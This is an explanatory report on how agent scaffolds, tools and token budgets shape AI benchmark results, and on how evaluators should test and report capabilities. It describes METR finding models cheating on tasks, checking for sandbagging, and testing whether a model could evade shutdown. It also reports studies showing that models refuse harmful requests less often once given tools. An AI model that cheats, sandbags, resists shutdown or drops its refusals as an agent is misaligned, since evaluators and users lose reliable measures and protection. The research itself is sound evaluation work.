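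In an invented example with 50 tasks and two scaffolds, suppose M = 1, S = 0.5, MS = 0.5, TM = 1, TS = 1 and E = 3.3. The pair reliability is 2 ÷ 2.106, or 0.95. The model reliability is 1 ÷ (1 + 0.02 + 0.25 + 0.033), or 0.77. Using 500 tasks raises the model reliability only to 0.80, because the 0.25 from the scaffolds remains. Using four scaffolds with the original 50 tasks raises it to 0.86.

Hardy and colleagues found the same pattern on HAL's nine benchmarks:

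| Benchmark | Kind of task | Pairs | Models | Models, with unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | Reproducing research | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| SciCode | Scientific programming | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| ScienceAgentBench | Scientific data analysis | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| τ-bench Airline | Customer service | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Bug fixes | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
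| USACO | Programming contests | 0.99 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| GAIA | Research questions | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| AssistantBench | Web research | 0.94 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Online Mind2Web | Live websites | 0.97 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

HAL's rankings of complete model-scaffold pairs are reliable on every benchmark. Its rankings of the underlying models are much less reliable, and adding any number of tasks of the same kind would raise their reliability by no more than 0.10. A company can put considerable trust in a pair's leaderboard position if it will use that exact pair, at least for similar tasks. It can rely on the ranking much less if it plans to put the model in its own scaffold, especially for web tasks.

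The model figures are uncertain because each benchmark has only two or three scaffolds. USACO has 13 models and 14 model-scaffold pairs, so almost every model ran in just one scaffold. The data for τ-bench Airline also include a scaffold that Kapoor and colleagues excluded from their own results after finding that its prompt contained examples from the benchmark. Reliability can also be low because the tested models are nearly equal, even if the benchmark has no flaw. "Model" here includes the effort setting, so GPT-5 at high effort and at minimal effort count as two models.

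Hardy and colleagues also estimated how closely rankings of the same models on the same tasks would agree under two different scaffolds. On a scale where 1 means full agreement, the estimate is 0.85 for CORE-Bench Hard and 0.15 for Online Mind2Web. The second estimate is uncertain, with a 95% interval from nearly 0 to 0.58. Scaffolds also affected which tasks an agent solved, probably more than models did. Two scaffolds with the same average score can therefore fail on different tasks, and a buyer with one particular kind of work would not see this difference on the leaderboard.

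Bulut's results for Terminal-Bench 2.0 are more encouraging about ranking models. The benchmark's creators ran many models in a reference scaffold called Terminus 2. Bulut removed those runs, estimated each model's ability from its results in other scaffolds, and compared the estimates with the Terminus 2 results. The correlation was 0.95 across the 25 models that had both. The models vary widely, which makes a high correlation easier to reach, and the order of two close rivals may still be unreliable. But the result suggests that the low figures on some HAL benchmarks are partly due to the small number of scaffolds tested and may not apply to every leaderboard.

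Using several benchmarks also makes model rankings more reliable. Hardy and colleagues project that one HAL benchmark ranks models for agent work in general with a reliability of about 0.44, and that spreading the same number of tasks over all nine would raise this to 0.75. Using about 14 tasks per benchmark would give a reliability of roughly 0.71 and cost $8,144, compared with more than $47,000 for the full set. These projections assume that new tasks and benchmarks resemble the existing ones.

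Testing more scaffolds would address the other weakness. To compare models, Bulut recommends running every new one in a fixed reference scaffold. Bulut also recommends running a few strong models in every new scaffold. This would take far fewer runs than testing every combination and would make it possible to compare results from companies that now submit only their own model in their own scaffold.

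## Interactions between components, and what it means for a model to have a capability

Testing more pairs of models and scaffolds gives better estimates of how much each contributes on average, but it doesn't remove the interaction between them. When the interaction is large, there may be no single answer to how much of a result came from the model, even with perfect data.

### Dividing the credit for one score

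Suppose an AI product solves 70% of a set of tasks, and its developer also tests it with reasoning, tools or both switched off:

| | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning | 10% | 15% |
| With reasoning | 30% | 70% |

Adding both reasoning and tools raises the bare model's score by 60 points. If the developer adds reasoning first, it adds 20 points and tools then add 40. If the developer adds tools first, they add 5 points and reasoning then adds 55. Reasoning therefore contributes 20 or 55 points depending on the order, and the table provides no basis for preferring either order.

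The two changes add 20 and 5 points separately, so the other 35 points of the gain appear only when both are present. There is also an extra gain from combining them when the effects are measured in odds instead of percentage points. If each change multiplied the odds of success by a fixed factor, the full product would score about 40%, not 70%.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory, gives each component one number by averaging its contribution over every possible order:

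**reasoning = (20 + 55) ÷ 2 = 37.5 points**

**tools = (5 + 40) ÷ 2 = 22.5 points**

These values add up to the total gain of 60. The gains from adding each component alone add up to only 25, and the losses from removing each one from the full product add up to 95.

In this example, the Shapley value splits the shared 35 points equally between reasoning and tools. The equal split is a convention, and no experiment could show that 17.5 of those points belong to tools. The 37.5 points assigned to reasoning also don't predict what a user would see, because turning reasoning on in the bare model gains 20 points and turning it off in the full product loses 55.

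The result also depends on what counts as a component. The calculation above assumes the model is present. If the model counts as a third component, and the score is zero without it, the Shapley values are about 34 points for the model, 22 for reasoning and 14 for tools. The credit for reasoning falls from 37.5 to 22 points even though the test scores are unchanged.

### Shapley values for five agent components

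Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, calculated Shapley values for five parts of an agent: tool use, memory, an instruction to plan, an instruction to reason step by step, and a prompt to review each step. Each part can be on or off, which gives 2^5 = 32 combinations. Liu ran all of them with the small open model Llama-3.1-8B, on 100 factual questions from HotpotQA and 100 school mathematics problems from GSM8K. These are the Shapley values, in points out of 100:

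| Component | HotpotQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Tool use | +17.7 | +19.4 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | +2.8 | +2.3 |
| Self-review | +0.4 | +6.5 |
| Memory | −1.6 | +1.5 |
| Planning | −2.9 | −5.7 |

Tools account for most of the gain on both benchmarks, and the planning instruction lowers the score on average. Over ten runs on HotpotQA, this model scored 23.3 with tools alone but only 17.7 with all five components.

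A component can have a Shapley value near zero because it helps in some combinations and hurts in others. In the main HotpotQA run, adding self-review to tools lowered the score by 7.2 points, but adding it to tools and step-by-step reasoning raised the score by 5.4. In the ten repeated runs, the loss was 4.0 points and the gain was 0.5, so the evidence for harm is stronger than the evidence for benefit. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, adding self-review to tools raised the score by 7.2 points, though Liu ran that test only once.

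The GSM8K values may overstate how much tools contribute. Shapley values add up to the difference between the full system's score and the bare model's. Here they add up to 24.0, which is the full system's score, so the bare model must have scored about zero, which is implausibly low for school mathematics. Something in the set-up, such as the required answer format or the limit of 256 tokens per step, may have stopped the model from giving answers it could have worked out.

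Shapley values also assume that researchers can remove one component and leave the others unchanged. *How Much Heavy Lifting Can an Agent Harness Do?* (2026) points out that in many agents, one call to the model produces the plan, the current beliefs about the task and any revisions. Deleting the instruction to plan may not stop the model from planning. The paper argues that credit is well defined only when each component runs outside that shared call.

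Shapley values can still be informative. *Understanding and Optimizing Agentic Workflows via Shapley value* (2025) compared them with another model's grades of each module's work on algebra problems. The correlations were 0.81 for planning, 0.77 for reasoning and 0.67 for action, so modules with higher values tended to produce better work.

### Rankings that depend on the scaffold

Some real agents also show large interactions. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three scaffolds on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require researching on the web, working with files and calculating. The models had three attempts at each question, with reasoning turned off.

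One of the scaffolds was ReAct. In the planner-actor-rater scaffold, the same model takes three roles: it plans the next steps, carries them out, and then checks the answer and may ask for more work. In the planner-executor scaffold, the model writes a full plan without using tools, and a second prompt has it carry out that plan. On the 86 harder questions, the scores were:

| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-executor |
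|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 50.7% | 24.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 74.4% | 71.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 83.7% | 82.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% |

Each scaffold puts a different model first. Opus 4.7's score varies by 28 points across the scaffolds, compared with 6 points for GPT-5.5.

The ReAct scaffold had different tools, including an interactive browser instead of a search tool, so its scores reflect more than the design of the loop. The other two scaffolds had identical tools, so comparing them gives better evidence of the loop's effect. When the scaffold changes from planner-actor-rater to planner-executor, Haiku's score falls by 26 points and Gemini's rises by 11. Haiku may write worse plans, or it may depend more on having its answers checked, but the scores alone can't show which.

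The table leaves out runs interrupted by a software fault, which affected only Claude models, mostly in the two scaffolds with a planner. If those runs count as failures, Opus's range shrinks to 14 points and GPT-5.5 takes first place in the planner-actor-rater scaffold. Haiku loses 20 points instead of 26, so the contrast between Haiku and Gemini remains. Counting the runs as failures is harsh on Claude, but leaving them out may be too generous, because the fault was probably more common in long runs on hard questions. It occurred when a model tried to open a web page whose address the software had already removed from the history.

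Turning reasoning off may also have made the scaffolds matter more. A separate planning step could help less when a model already plans in its private reasoning, so these results may not hold with the settings most people use.

A smaller experiment used τ-bench, which simulates customer service. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, ran three models in the benchmark's four scaffolds, on the same 15 retail tasks:

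| Scaffold | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-calling | 0.733 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Few-shot (with worked examples) | 0.733 | 0.533 | 0.600 |
| Act (actions without written thoughts) | 0.667 | 0.600 | 0.667 |
| ReAct | 0.533 | 0.467 | 0.400 |

GPT-4o's score differs by 0.267, or four tasks, between the tool-calling and ReAct scaffolds. GPT-4o ties with Sonnet in the Act scaffold and comes last in ReAct. Sonnet leads Haiku by one task in three of the scaffolds and by three tasks in the few-shot scaffold.

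This is weak evidence of interaction because each model-scaffold pair ran only once. When the researchers repeated Sonnet's tool-calling run, its score rose from 0.733 to 0.867, a change of two tasks. The difference between the highest- and lowest-scoring scaffolds was not statistically significant for any model. The most consistent finding, that ReAct was the worst scaffold for all three models, could be true without any interaction.

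### Claude models in Claude Code

In December 2025, the team behind the HAL leaderboard reported a larger reversal on CORE-Bench Hard in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. The team had been testing models in its own scaffold, CORE-Agent, and then ran four Claude models in Claude Code:

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
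| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |

Opus 4.5 appeared to be worse than Opus 4.1 in CORE-Agent, but led it by 36 points in Claude Code. The benchmark has only 45 tasks, so chance could explain the four tasks Opus 4.1 lost in the switch to Claude Code, but the 16 that Opus 4.5 gained are far too many. Opus 4.5's run was also cheaper in Claude Code, where HAL's page for *Claude Code* lists a cost of $87, than in CORE-Agent, where HAL's page for *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* lists $169.

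Nicholas Carlini, who told the team about the Claude Code result, also found grading errors in the benchmark. Correcting them raised Opus 4.5's score in Claude Code from 78% to 95%. The rise from 42% to 78% is therefore a better measure of the scaffold's effect than the rise from 42% to 95%, which includes the effect of the corrected grading.

The HAL team had expected to use one scaffold for many models. It says it is unsure what caused the jump but proposes two explanations. The Claude 4.5 models may be better tuned to Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may help weaker models but hinder stronger ones.

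### Training a model inside its own scaffold

Suppose a developer uses reinforcement learning to train a model to fix bugs. The scaffold's editing tool requires the model to quote the old lines exactly before it writes the new ones. If the quote is inexact, the edit fails and the attempt earns no reward, so training makes exact quotes more likely. The model may also learn how much of a file to open at once in that scaffold, or when to start a subagent.

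Another scaffold might identify lines by number. The model's practice at quoting is then useless, and the model may keep requesting edits in the old format. Its score falls even though its weights haven't changed. Training on many different scaffolds would probably reduce this problem, because habits that suit only one scaffold would earn less reward overall.

Some of this is documented. OpenAI has said that it trains its models with their earlier reasoning retained, a feature of its own products. Guo and colleagues review research on training agents in environments similar to those where they will work, partly to reduce the mismatch between training and use. The HAL team notes that developers can train their models to suit their own scaffolds.

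The claim that training in Claude Code caused the jump on CORE-Bench is only an inference from the pattern of scores. That pattern is uneven, since the older Sonnet 4 also gained 14 points.

Other benchmarks show that a developer's own scaffold isn't always the best one for its model. METR found no clear advantage for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code over a simple ReAct loop. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, Guo and colleagues list Claude Opus 4.6 at 58.0% in Claude Code and 76.4% in Meta-Harness, a scaffold that researchers improved through automated search. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 59.4% in Google's Gemini CLI and 80.2% in a scaffold from another team, TongAgents. But GPT-5 did best in OpenAI's Codex, scoring 49.6% there and 33.9% in mini-SWE-agent.

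These public submissions use different prompts and budgets, and some teams may have tuned their scaffolds to the benchmark. These differences could outweigh any benefit from training a model in its own scaffold. A developer could test for that benefit directly by training copies of one model in different scaffolds and running every copy in every scaffold. Outsiders could run a simpler test by changing only the names and formats of a scaffold's tools and measuring how much the score falls.

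### Whether better models need less scaffolding

Published scores on SWE-bench Verified seem to show scaffolds mattering less as models improve. These ranges come from the survey by Guo and colleagues and leave out the developers' own scaffolds:

| Model | Lowest score | Highest score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.6% | 53.6% | 20.0 points |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | 63.2% | 10.4 points |
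| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.9% | 72.4% | 7.5 points |
| Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 | 73.2% | 77.6% | 4.4 points |

The last row compares Opus 4 (73.2%) with Opus 4.5 (77.6%), so the 4.4-point difference is not the effect of a scaffold on one model. Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% in mini-SWE-agent and 77.6% in the much larger OpenHands, a difference of 0.8 points. Opus 4 scored 67.6% in mini-SWE-agent and 73.2% in a version of SWE-agent with more tools, a difference of 5.6 points.

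The first row may mix two versions of a model as well. The 33.6% result is dated 20 June 2024, and according to the survey, results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet refer to its October version only where a version is specified. Without that result, the range is 49.0% to 53.6%, or 4.6 points, and the steady narrowing disappears. Reasoning settings and the number of scaffolds also differ between rows.

On harder tasks, scaffolds still make a large difference for recent models. Guo and colleagues found 20 models on the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard with results from at least three scaffolds. The median gap between a model's best and worst scores was 13.6 points.

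Before running the GAIA experiment, Starace predicted that scaffolds would matter less for stronger models. The results on the 53 easier questions matched the prediction, with a gap between the best and worst scaffolds of 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On the harder questions, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points. If the interrupted runs count as failures, Sonnet has the smallest gap on both sets of questions. A strong model may succeed on an easy task in almost any scaffold but still need a good one for a hard task.

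Some of a scaffold's work, including checking results and recovering from errors, moves into the weights as developers train models on agent work. Mini-SWE-agent has only about 100 lines of code and leaves most decisions to the model, yet with Opus 4.5 it nearly matches OpenHands. An older model, GPT-4o, scored 38.8% in Agentless, where engineers fixed the sequence of steps in advance, but only 23.2% in SWE-agent, which let the model choose the steps.

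New work for scaffolds also keeps appearing. As people give agents longer tasks, scaffolds have to save progress, undo mistakes and divide work among several models. Guo and colleagues argue that training changes which scaffold works best, so designers have to keep revising it. Training also can't put the current contents of a customer's files into the weights, or give the model permission to edit those files, so even a better model, which may need less advice on how to fix a bug, still needs a way to open the file.

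### Too much credit and too little

Zhang and colleagues found that models' scores on their own benchmark, ComtradeBench, had included credit for work done by the scaffold. Agents had to download pages of trade records from a simulated service that sometimes failed, remove duplicates and totals, and submit the cleaned data. Kimi and Claude both scored 97.5 out of 100, but a script with no language model scored 96.8. The scaffold retried failed downloads, fetched every page, removed the duplicates and submitted the result, which left almost nothing for the model to decide.

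The scoring program had a separate fault. It checked the format of the data and the agent's own report, but not whether the records were right. Invented records therefore got the same score as correct ones.

The researchers then left the decisions to the model and compared its submission with the true records. Average scores on five tasks now ranged from 0.974 for Claude Fable 5 to zero for Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-7B. Fixing only the scoring would not have separated the models, because the original scaffold produced identical submissions from all seven models tested with it.

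Llama retrieved about 83% of the records when a scaffold handled the pages and wrote the final file. When it had to do everything itself, it fetched records but submitted an empty file and scored zero. That score is fair for the complete job, but it doesn't show that the model lacked every skill the job required.

Even strong models scored very low on a larger task, with a best average of 0.127. They had to copy 750 cleaned records into one submission, which would take about 40,000 tokens, but the limit was 6,000 or 12,000 depending on the model. As in part of the dispute over Apple's puzzles, the test mainly measured how much the model could write.

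Testing a model with almost no scaffold can greatly underestimate what someone could build with it. Guo and colleagues list GPT-4o at 13.1% without a specialised scaffold on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on realistic websites. It scored 54.6% in the WebOperator scaffold.

### Three views of where a capability lies

One ComtradeBench task illustrates the disagreement. GPT-4o had to download records and remove the duplicates, and it succeeded in 14 of 30 runs. It always requested page 0 first, although the service numbered its pages from 1. In the 14 successful runs, it eventually tried page 1, got the records and removed the duplicates perfectly. In the other 16, it kept requesting page 0 and submitted no records.

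On one view, GPT-4o can remove the duplicates, because that capability is in its weights and a hint about page numbers would reveal it. Researchers often assume this when they discuss elicitation. The view explains why a better model usually raises the score in an unchanged scaffold. In Terminal-Bench's reference scaffold, GPT-5 scored 35.2%, GPT-5.2 54.0% and GPT-5.3-Codex 64.7%. The view is also useful for questions about stolen weights.

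This view depends on distinguishing help that reveals a capability from help that supplies it. A hint about page numbers contains no method for removing duplicates, so GPT-4o deserves credit for that step, but the original ComtradeBench scaffold removed the duplicates itself, so the model deserves no credit there. If replacing the model with a much weaker one, or with a simple script, barely changes the score, the scaffold is probably responsible for most of it. Some help is harder to classify, such as a checklist, which may remind a model of something it knows or teach it a method it lacks.

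A second view is that the capability belongs to the whole system. GPT-4o can't download anything without software, and together the model and scaffold succeeded in 14 of 30 runs. This view fits the GAIA and CORE-Bench results, in which changing the scaffold can change which model does better. It doesn't explain as well why many models keep their advantage in a new scaffold, as Bulut found on Terminal-Bench.

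In *Talking about Large Language Models* (2022), Murray Shanahan argues that a bare model doesn't know or believe anything in the full sense, because it only predicts which words are likely to follow others. Shanahan considers "know" and "believe" more appropriate for a larger system that can check its statements against the world. The argument is about knowledge and belief, so someone could accept it and still hold that a bare model can translate a sentence or solve an equation.

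*Going Whole Hog* (Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, 2025) argues that a low-level description, such as "just a next-token predictor", doesn't rule out knowledge or belief, and that philosophers should start from what the models visibly do, such as answer questions. This is a good reply to anyone who treats next-token prediction as proof of inability. But it doesn't show how much the model and the scaffold each contributed when a scaffold has helped, because the visible behaviour then comes from the whole system.

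Crediting the whole system can also be a sensible precaution when outsiders don't know how it works. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, credits "a product from OpenAI" with building symbolic models of the ARC-AGI-3 games, and complains that little is public about how the system works. In this case, though, the model deserves the credit for the notes, because Astra wrote them itself and the standard scaffold for those games contained no strategy.

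On the third view, a claim about a capability is incomplete unless it states the conditions. Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin's account in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024) can support this view. They propose, roughly, that a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed at the task if it tried, with "tried" given a technical meaning for language models. A failed test is therefore weak evidence of inability if the prompt never got the model to attempt the task. Their account still assigns the capability to the model, but whether the model counts as reliable depends on the help it gets and the success rate required.

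Stating the conditions settles most of the disagreement about GPT-4o. The model removed the duplicates in every run where it had the records, but without guidance it didn't reliably get the records from this service.

One objection is that generous enough conditions would give every model every capability, since any model can "solve" a problem if the answer is in its prompt. Zhang and colleagues propose a rule that helps: the scaffold must leave to the model all the decisions that the score is supposed to measure. If it doesn't, researchers should either return those decisions to the model or describe the result as the system's score.

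The third view seems the most useful because it includes what is right in the other two. On this view, saying that the weights have a capability means that the model would succeed reliably in at least one feasible scaffold that doesn't supply the solution. Reliable success in one such scaffold proves the claim, while failure in a few only makes it less likely. A claim about the whole system is about the model in one particular scaffold with particular settings.

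Stating the conditions also makes a component's effect easier to report. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) recommends stating what a component changes, which outcome it affects and what resources it uses. For the invented product that solves 70% of its tasks, the developer could publish all four scores and their costs. Customers would then see that reasoning adds 55 points if they already have the tools and 20 if they don't.

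## Testing what the whole system can do

The right way to test an AI system depends on what the results are for. One company may want to choose between two models, another may be about to give its staff a particular coding agent, and a government may want to know how much a model could help someone plan a cyberattack.

### Matching the test to the question

| Question | Suitable test |
|---|---|
| Which model is better? | Run every model in the same scaffold, or run every model in several scaffolds |
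| How will this product behave? | Test that exact product, with the settings its users will have |
| What is the most this model could do? | Tune the prompts, tools, settings and scaffold for the model, and try several scaffolds |

Testing models in the same scaffold gives a clear ranking, but the order may change in another scaffold. Zhang and colleagues recommend testing at least two models in two clearly different scaffolds, with the same tasks, scoring and stopping rules. Even then, a model may score far below the best it can do. Claude Opus 4.5 did so on CORE-Bench Hard until the HAL team ran it in Claude Code.

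A product test should include the default reasoning effort, the system prompt, any router or filters, and tasks like the ones users will bring. The result is a poor basis for comparing models, because a better scaffold can make up for a weaker model. The result can also make a model look safer than it is, because the product's filters may block answers that the model could give.

Finding the most a model could do requires elicitation, which can take experts weeks. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists techniques such as better prompts, tools, multiple attempts, agent scaffolds and teams of agents. An ordinary customer may get much worse results than the experts. A comparison based on elicited scores can also favour whichever model the experts spent more time on.

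The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a group of governments that includes the US, the UK and the EU. Its guidance, *Best Practice* (2026), recommends scoring all models the same way. But it allows different prompts and settings for each model when the aim is to find out what each can do, because a prompt that suits one model may work badly with another.

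Evaluators who tune a system should report its score on tasks they did not use for tuning. Suppose they try 20 prompts on the same 100 tasks, and each prompt has a 50% chance of success on each task. Each score then has a standard error of 5 points, so if the results are independent, the best score will typically be about 59% by luck alone. The International Network suggests using a few tasks for first experiments, about 70% to 80% for tuning, and the remaining 20% to 30% only for the final score.

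### What a test report should state

Readers can interpret a score properly only if they know how the evaluators got it. A report should state at least:

- Model version: the exact version and the company that served it, since providers may run the same model with different context limits or lower numerical precision.
- Effort: the reasoning setting and any settings that control randomness.
- Tools: what each tool does, how the prompt describes it, and whether the agent could use the internet.
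- Memory rule: what the software sends back with each call, and when it deletes or summarises the history.
- Scaffold version: the code and prompts, including the rules for retrying and stopping.
- Budget: the limits on tokens, turns and time, and how many runs reached them.
- Attempts: how many the system made at each task, and how the software averaged them or picked one.
- Cost: the total, and preferably the cost per solved task.

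Zhang and colleagues propose a similar list, the Harness Card, which also covers permissions and when a person must approve an action. The International Network asks evaluators to record whether the model's safeguards were on and to keep full logs, because without them a reader can't tell whether a model failed a task, refused it or gave the answer in the wrong format.

One objection to separating the model from the scaffold is that customers never use a model without other software. Zhang and colleagues agree that a company should judge a finished product as a whole, but point out that leaderboards present scores as facts about models.

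### Why a failed test proves less than a successful one

A model that fails at a dangerous task in every set-up the evaluators tried may still succeed in another. People who misuse the model won't be limited to the evaluators' scaffold, so decisions about releasing it depend mainly on the most it could do.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* describes a simulated attack on a computer network that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget of less than 30 million tokens. A test that stopped at 10 million tokens would have shown every model failing, including those that could finish with more. Longer tasks generally need more tokens, so a fixed budget is most likely to cut off the long tasks that matter most for safety.

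A model's abilities can also improve after its release without its developer changing it. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviewed techniques such as teaching a model to use a web browser or running it as an agent. When these techniques needed extra training, it typically took less than 1% of the computation used to train the original model. Many more people can therefore afford to improve a leading model than to train one.

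This matters most when a developer releases a model's weights. With a hosted model, the developer can monitor requests, block users or withdraw the model if someone finds a dangerous way to use it. The developer can't recall weights that people have downloaded. Anyone who has a copy can remove the safeguards, train the model further and attach scaffolds that didn't exist when evaluators tested it. A test before an open release should therefore allow for years of improvements by other people.

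Not every attacker can match the evaluators, though. AISI uses elicitation experiments to estimate what people with different levels of skill, knowledge and computing power could achieve. Results from a scaffold that needs a team of specialists and a large budget are better evidence of the risk from a government than from a petty criminal. But the difference between the two can shrink quickly if someone publishes the scaffold.

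### Compute-equivalent gain

Davidson and colleagues measured improvements made after training by asking how much more training would have had the same effect. Suppose developers train a model efficiently with an amount of computation C, and a tool or scaffold then raises its benchmark score. Let C′ be the computation they would have needed to reach that higher score through training alone. Then:

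**compute-equivalent gain = C′ ÷ C**

One example is Toolformer, a small language model that researchers trained to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine. With its tools, it beat GPT-3 on benchmarks of facts, mathematics and questions about dates. Training GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, roughly 21 times the 1.5 × 10²² or so used to train Toolformer's original model, so Davidson and colleagues put the gain on these benchmarks at more than 20. Teaching the model to use the tools added less than 0.1% to its training computation.

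The figure of 20 may overstate Toolformer's gain. The definition assumes efficient training, but GPT-3 was trained on too little text for its size by later standards, so a better-trained model could have matched it with less computation. The gain also applies only to those benchmarks. Toolformer had a translation tool too, but did not get noticeably better at translation.

Most of the techniques in the review had a gain above 5 on at least one benchmark, and some had gains above 20. However, running them can take much more computation. An agent scaffold called LATS helped GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on a set of programming problems, a gain of more than 10, but used about 80 times as much computation per answer. Compute-equivalent gain also can't measure a new ability, such as running chemistry experiments with laboratory equipment, because no amount of extra training would let a model without tools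 do this.

These figures are now mainly of historical interest. AISI still cites a range of 5 to 20, but the estimates come from models and techniques available by 2023. Developers have since trained models to reason step by step and use tools, so current models' weights already include some of the same gains. Applying another factor of 20 to a 2026 model would probably count those gains twice.

More recent estimates from AISI measure how computation during a task affects time horizons for cyber tasks, at an 80% success rate. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the horizon of leading models from about 2 hours to about 14. AISI had earlier estimated that the horizon doubles every 4.7 months with the smaller budget. At that rate, the same sevenfold increase would take about 13 months of progress in models.

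The 14-hour figure is uncertain because AISI listed the longest task in its set as 12 hours. But larger token budgets also raised scores on several other benchmarks. Going from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on two software benchmarks by about 25%. In AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, performance rose with the budget and showed no sign of levelling off. Extra tokens help most when an agent can check its work, for example by running code. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model stopped improving within its usual budget.

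The token budget also affects how fast AI seems to be improving, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. For models released over the previous year, AISI's trend in cyber ability was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. A government that looks only at scores from small token budgets could underestimate the current risk and how quickly it is growing.

### How METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

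In November 2025, METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model from OpenAI, before its release. It wanted to know whether OpenAI's models might soon speed up AI research more than tenfold, or acquire their own computing resources and avoid being shut down. It estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. It then looked for reasons why this estimate might be too low:

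| Change to the test | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| None | 2 h 42 min |
| Leave out seven faulty tasks | 3 h 28 min |
| Count successful cheating as success | About 3 h 50 min |
| Make both of these changes | About 5 h 15 min |
| Use OpenAI's Codex scaffold | Less than 1 h |

The faulty tasks had unclear instructions or needed something the agent didn't have. METR had another model check 385 runs for cheating. The model flagged 27, and people confirmed cheating in 14 of those. METR normally counts cheating as failure, but the higher estimate is useful as a cautious upper figure.

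METR also tried a simple scaffold with compaction, which seemed to do somewhat worse than its main scaffold. Codex did much worse, though METR could not run either on exactly the same tasks. METR's later comparison of Codex and Claude Code with its own scaffolds also found no clear advantage for the products. The token budget did not seem to limit the model's performance, since the model gained little after the first 5 million of the 32 million tokens allowed per attempt.

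It was harder to rule out sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately does worse than it can. METR examined 81 transcripts that included the model's reasoning and found no sign of sandbagging. But the separate model that METR used for this check had caught only 79% of artificial examples in an earlier test, and METR describes its evidence as weak. METR also relied partly on OpenAI's assurances, which it did not verify, that the company had shared any technique known to greatly improve performance and had not trained the model to hide its reasoning.

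OpenAI told METR during the evaluation that a bug might have affected the model, so METR collected its main results again. Outside evaluators might not have found such a bug themselves. OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve METR's report before publication, though METR says it didn't change its conclusions in response to their review.

METR then added a safety margin for future progress. It estimated how fast OpenAI's time horizons had been growing and assumed that OpenAI might have had an equally capable model for 60 days already. The 97.5th percentile of the resulting forecasts was a time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, about five times the measured value. METR used 20 hours as its upper bound to allow for other reasonable forecasting methods, and concluded that even this would probably be too short for either danger.

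Twenty hours is also well above the 5 hours 15 minutes that METR got by making both scoring changes, which leaves room for some errors in the test. METR believes that agents do worse on messy real work than on its tasks, which is another reason to be cautious about predicting disaster from the scores. But the forecast applied to only six months of development, and it assumed that progress would follow past trends, so it did not cover a sudden breakthrough.

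Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers leave a similar margin when deciding which abilities require extra protection. If a model would be dangerous with a 40-hour time horizon, and later scaffolds might double what it can do, the developer should add protections when the measured horizon reaches 20 hours. But nobody knows in advance how much later scaffolds will help.

### A model that refuses in chat may act as an agent

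Elicitation tests measure what a model can do, but a product's safety also depends on which requests the model refuses. Developers often check this by sending the model harmful requests in an ordinary chat. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the results hold when the same model has tools.

They gave eight open models the same harmful requests under several conditions. The first was an ordinary chat. In another, the prompt encouraged the model to act as an agent but offered no tools. The researchers also tested models with tools available, first asking for an ordinary reply and then telling the model to act. These are the percentages of requests the models refused:

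| Model | Chat | Agent prompt, no tools | Tools available, asked to reply | Tools available, told to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 97.1% | 99.0% | 78.7% | 53.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 96.9% | 81.1% | 29.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 96.3% | 55.1% | 9.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2% | 97.4% | 71.5% | 60.7% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 72.5% | 80.6% | 64.2% | 45.4% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5% | 94.0% | 87.1% | 78.0% |
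| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5% | 92.1% | 85.7% | 67.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8% | 98.1% | 88.9% | 79.4% |

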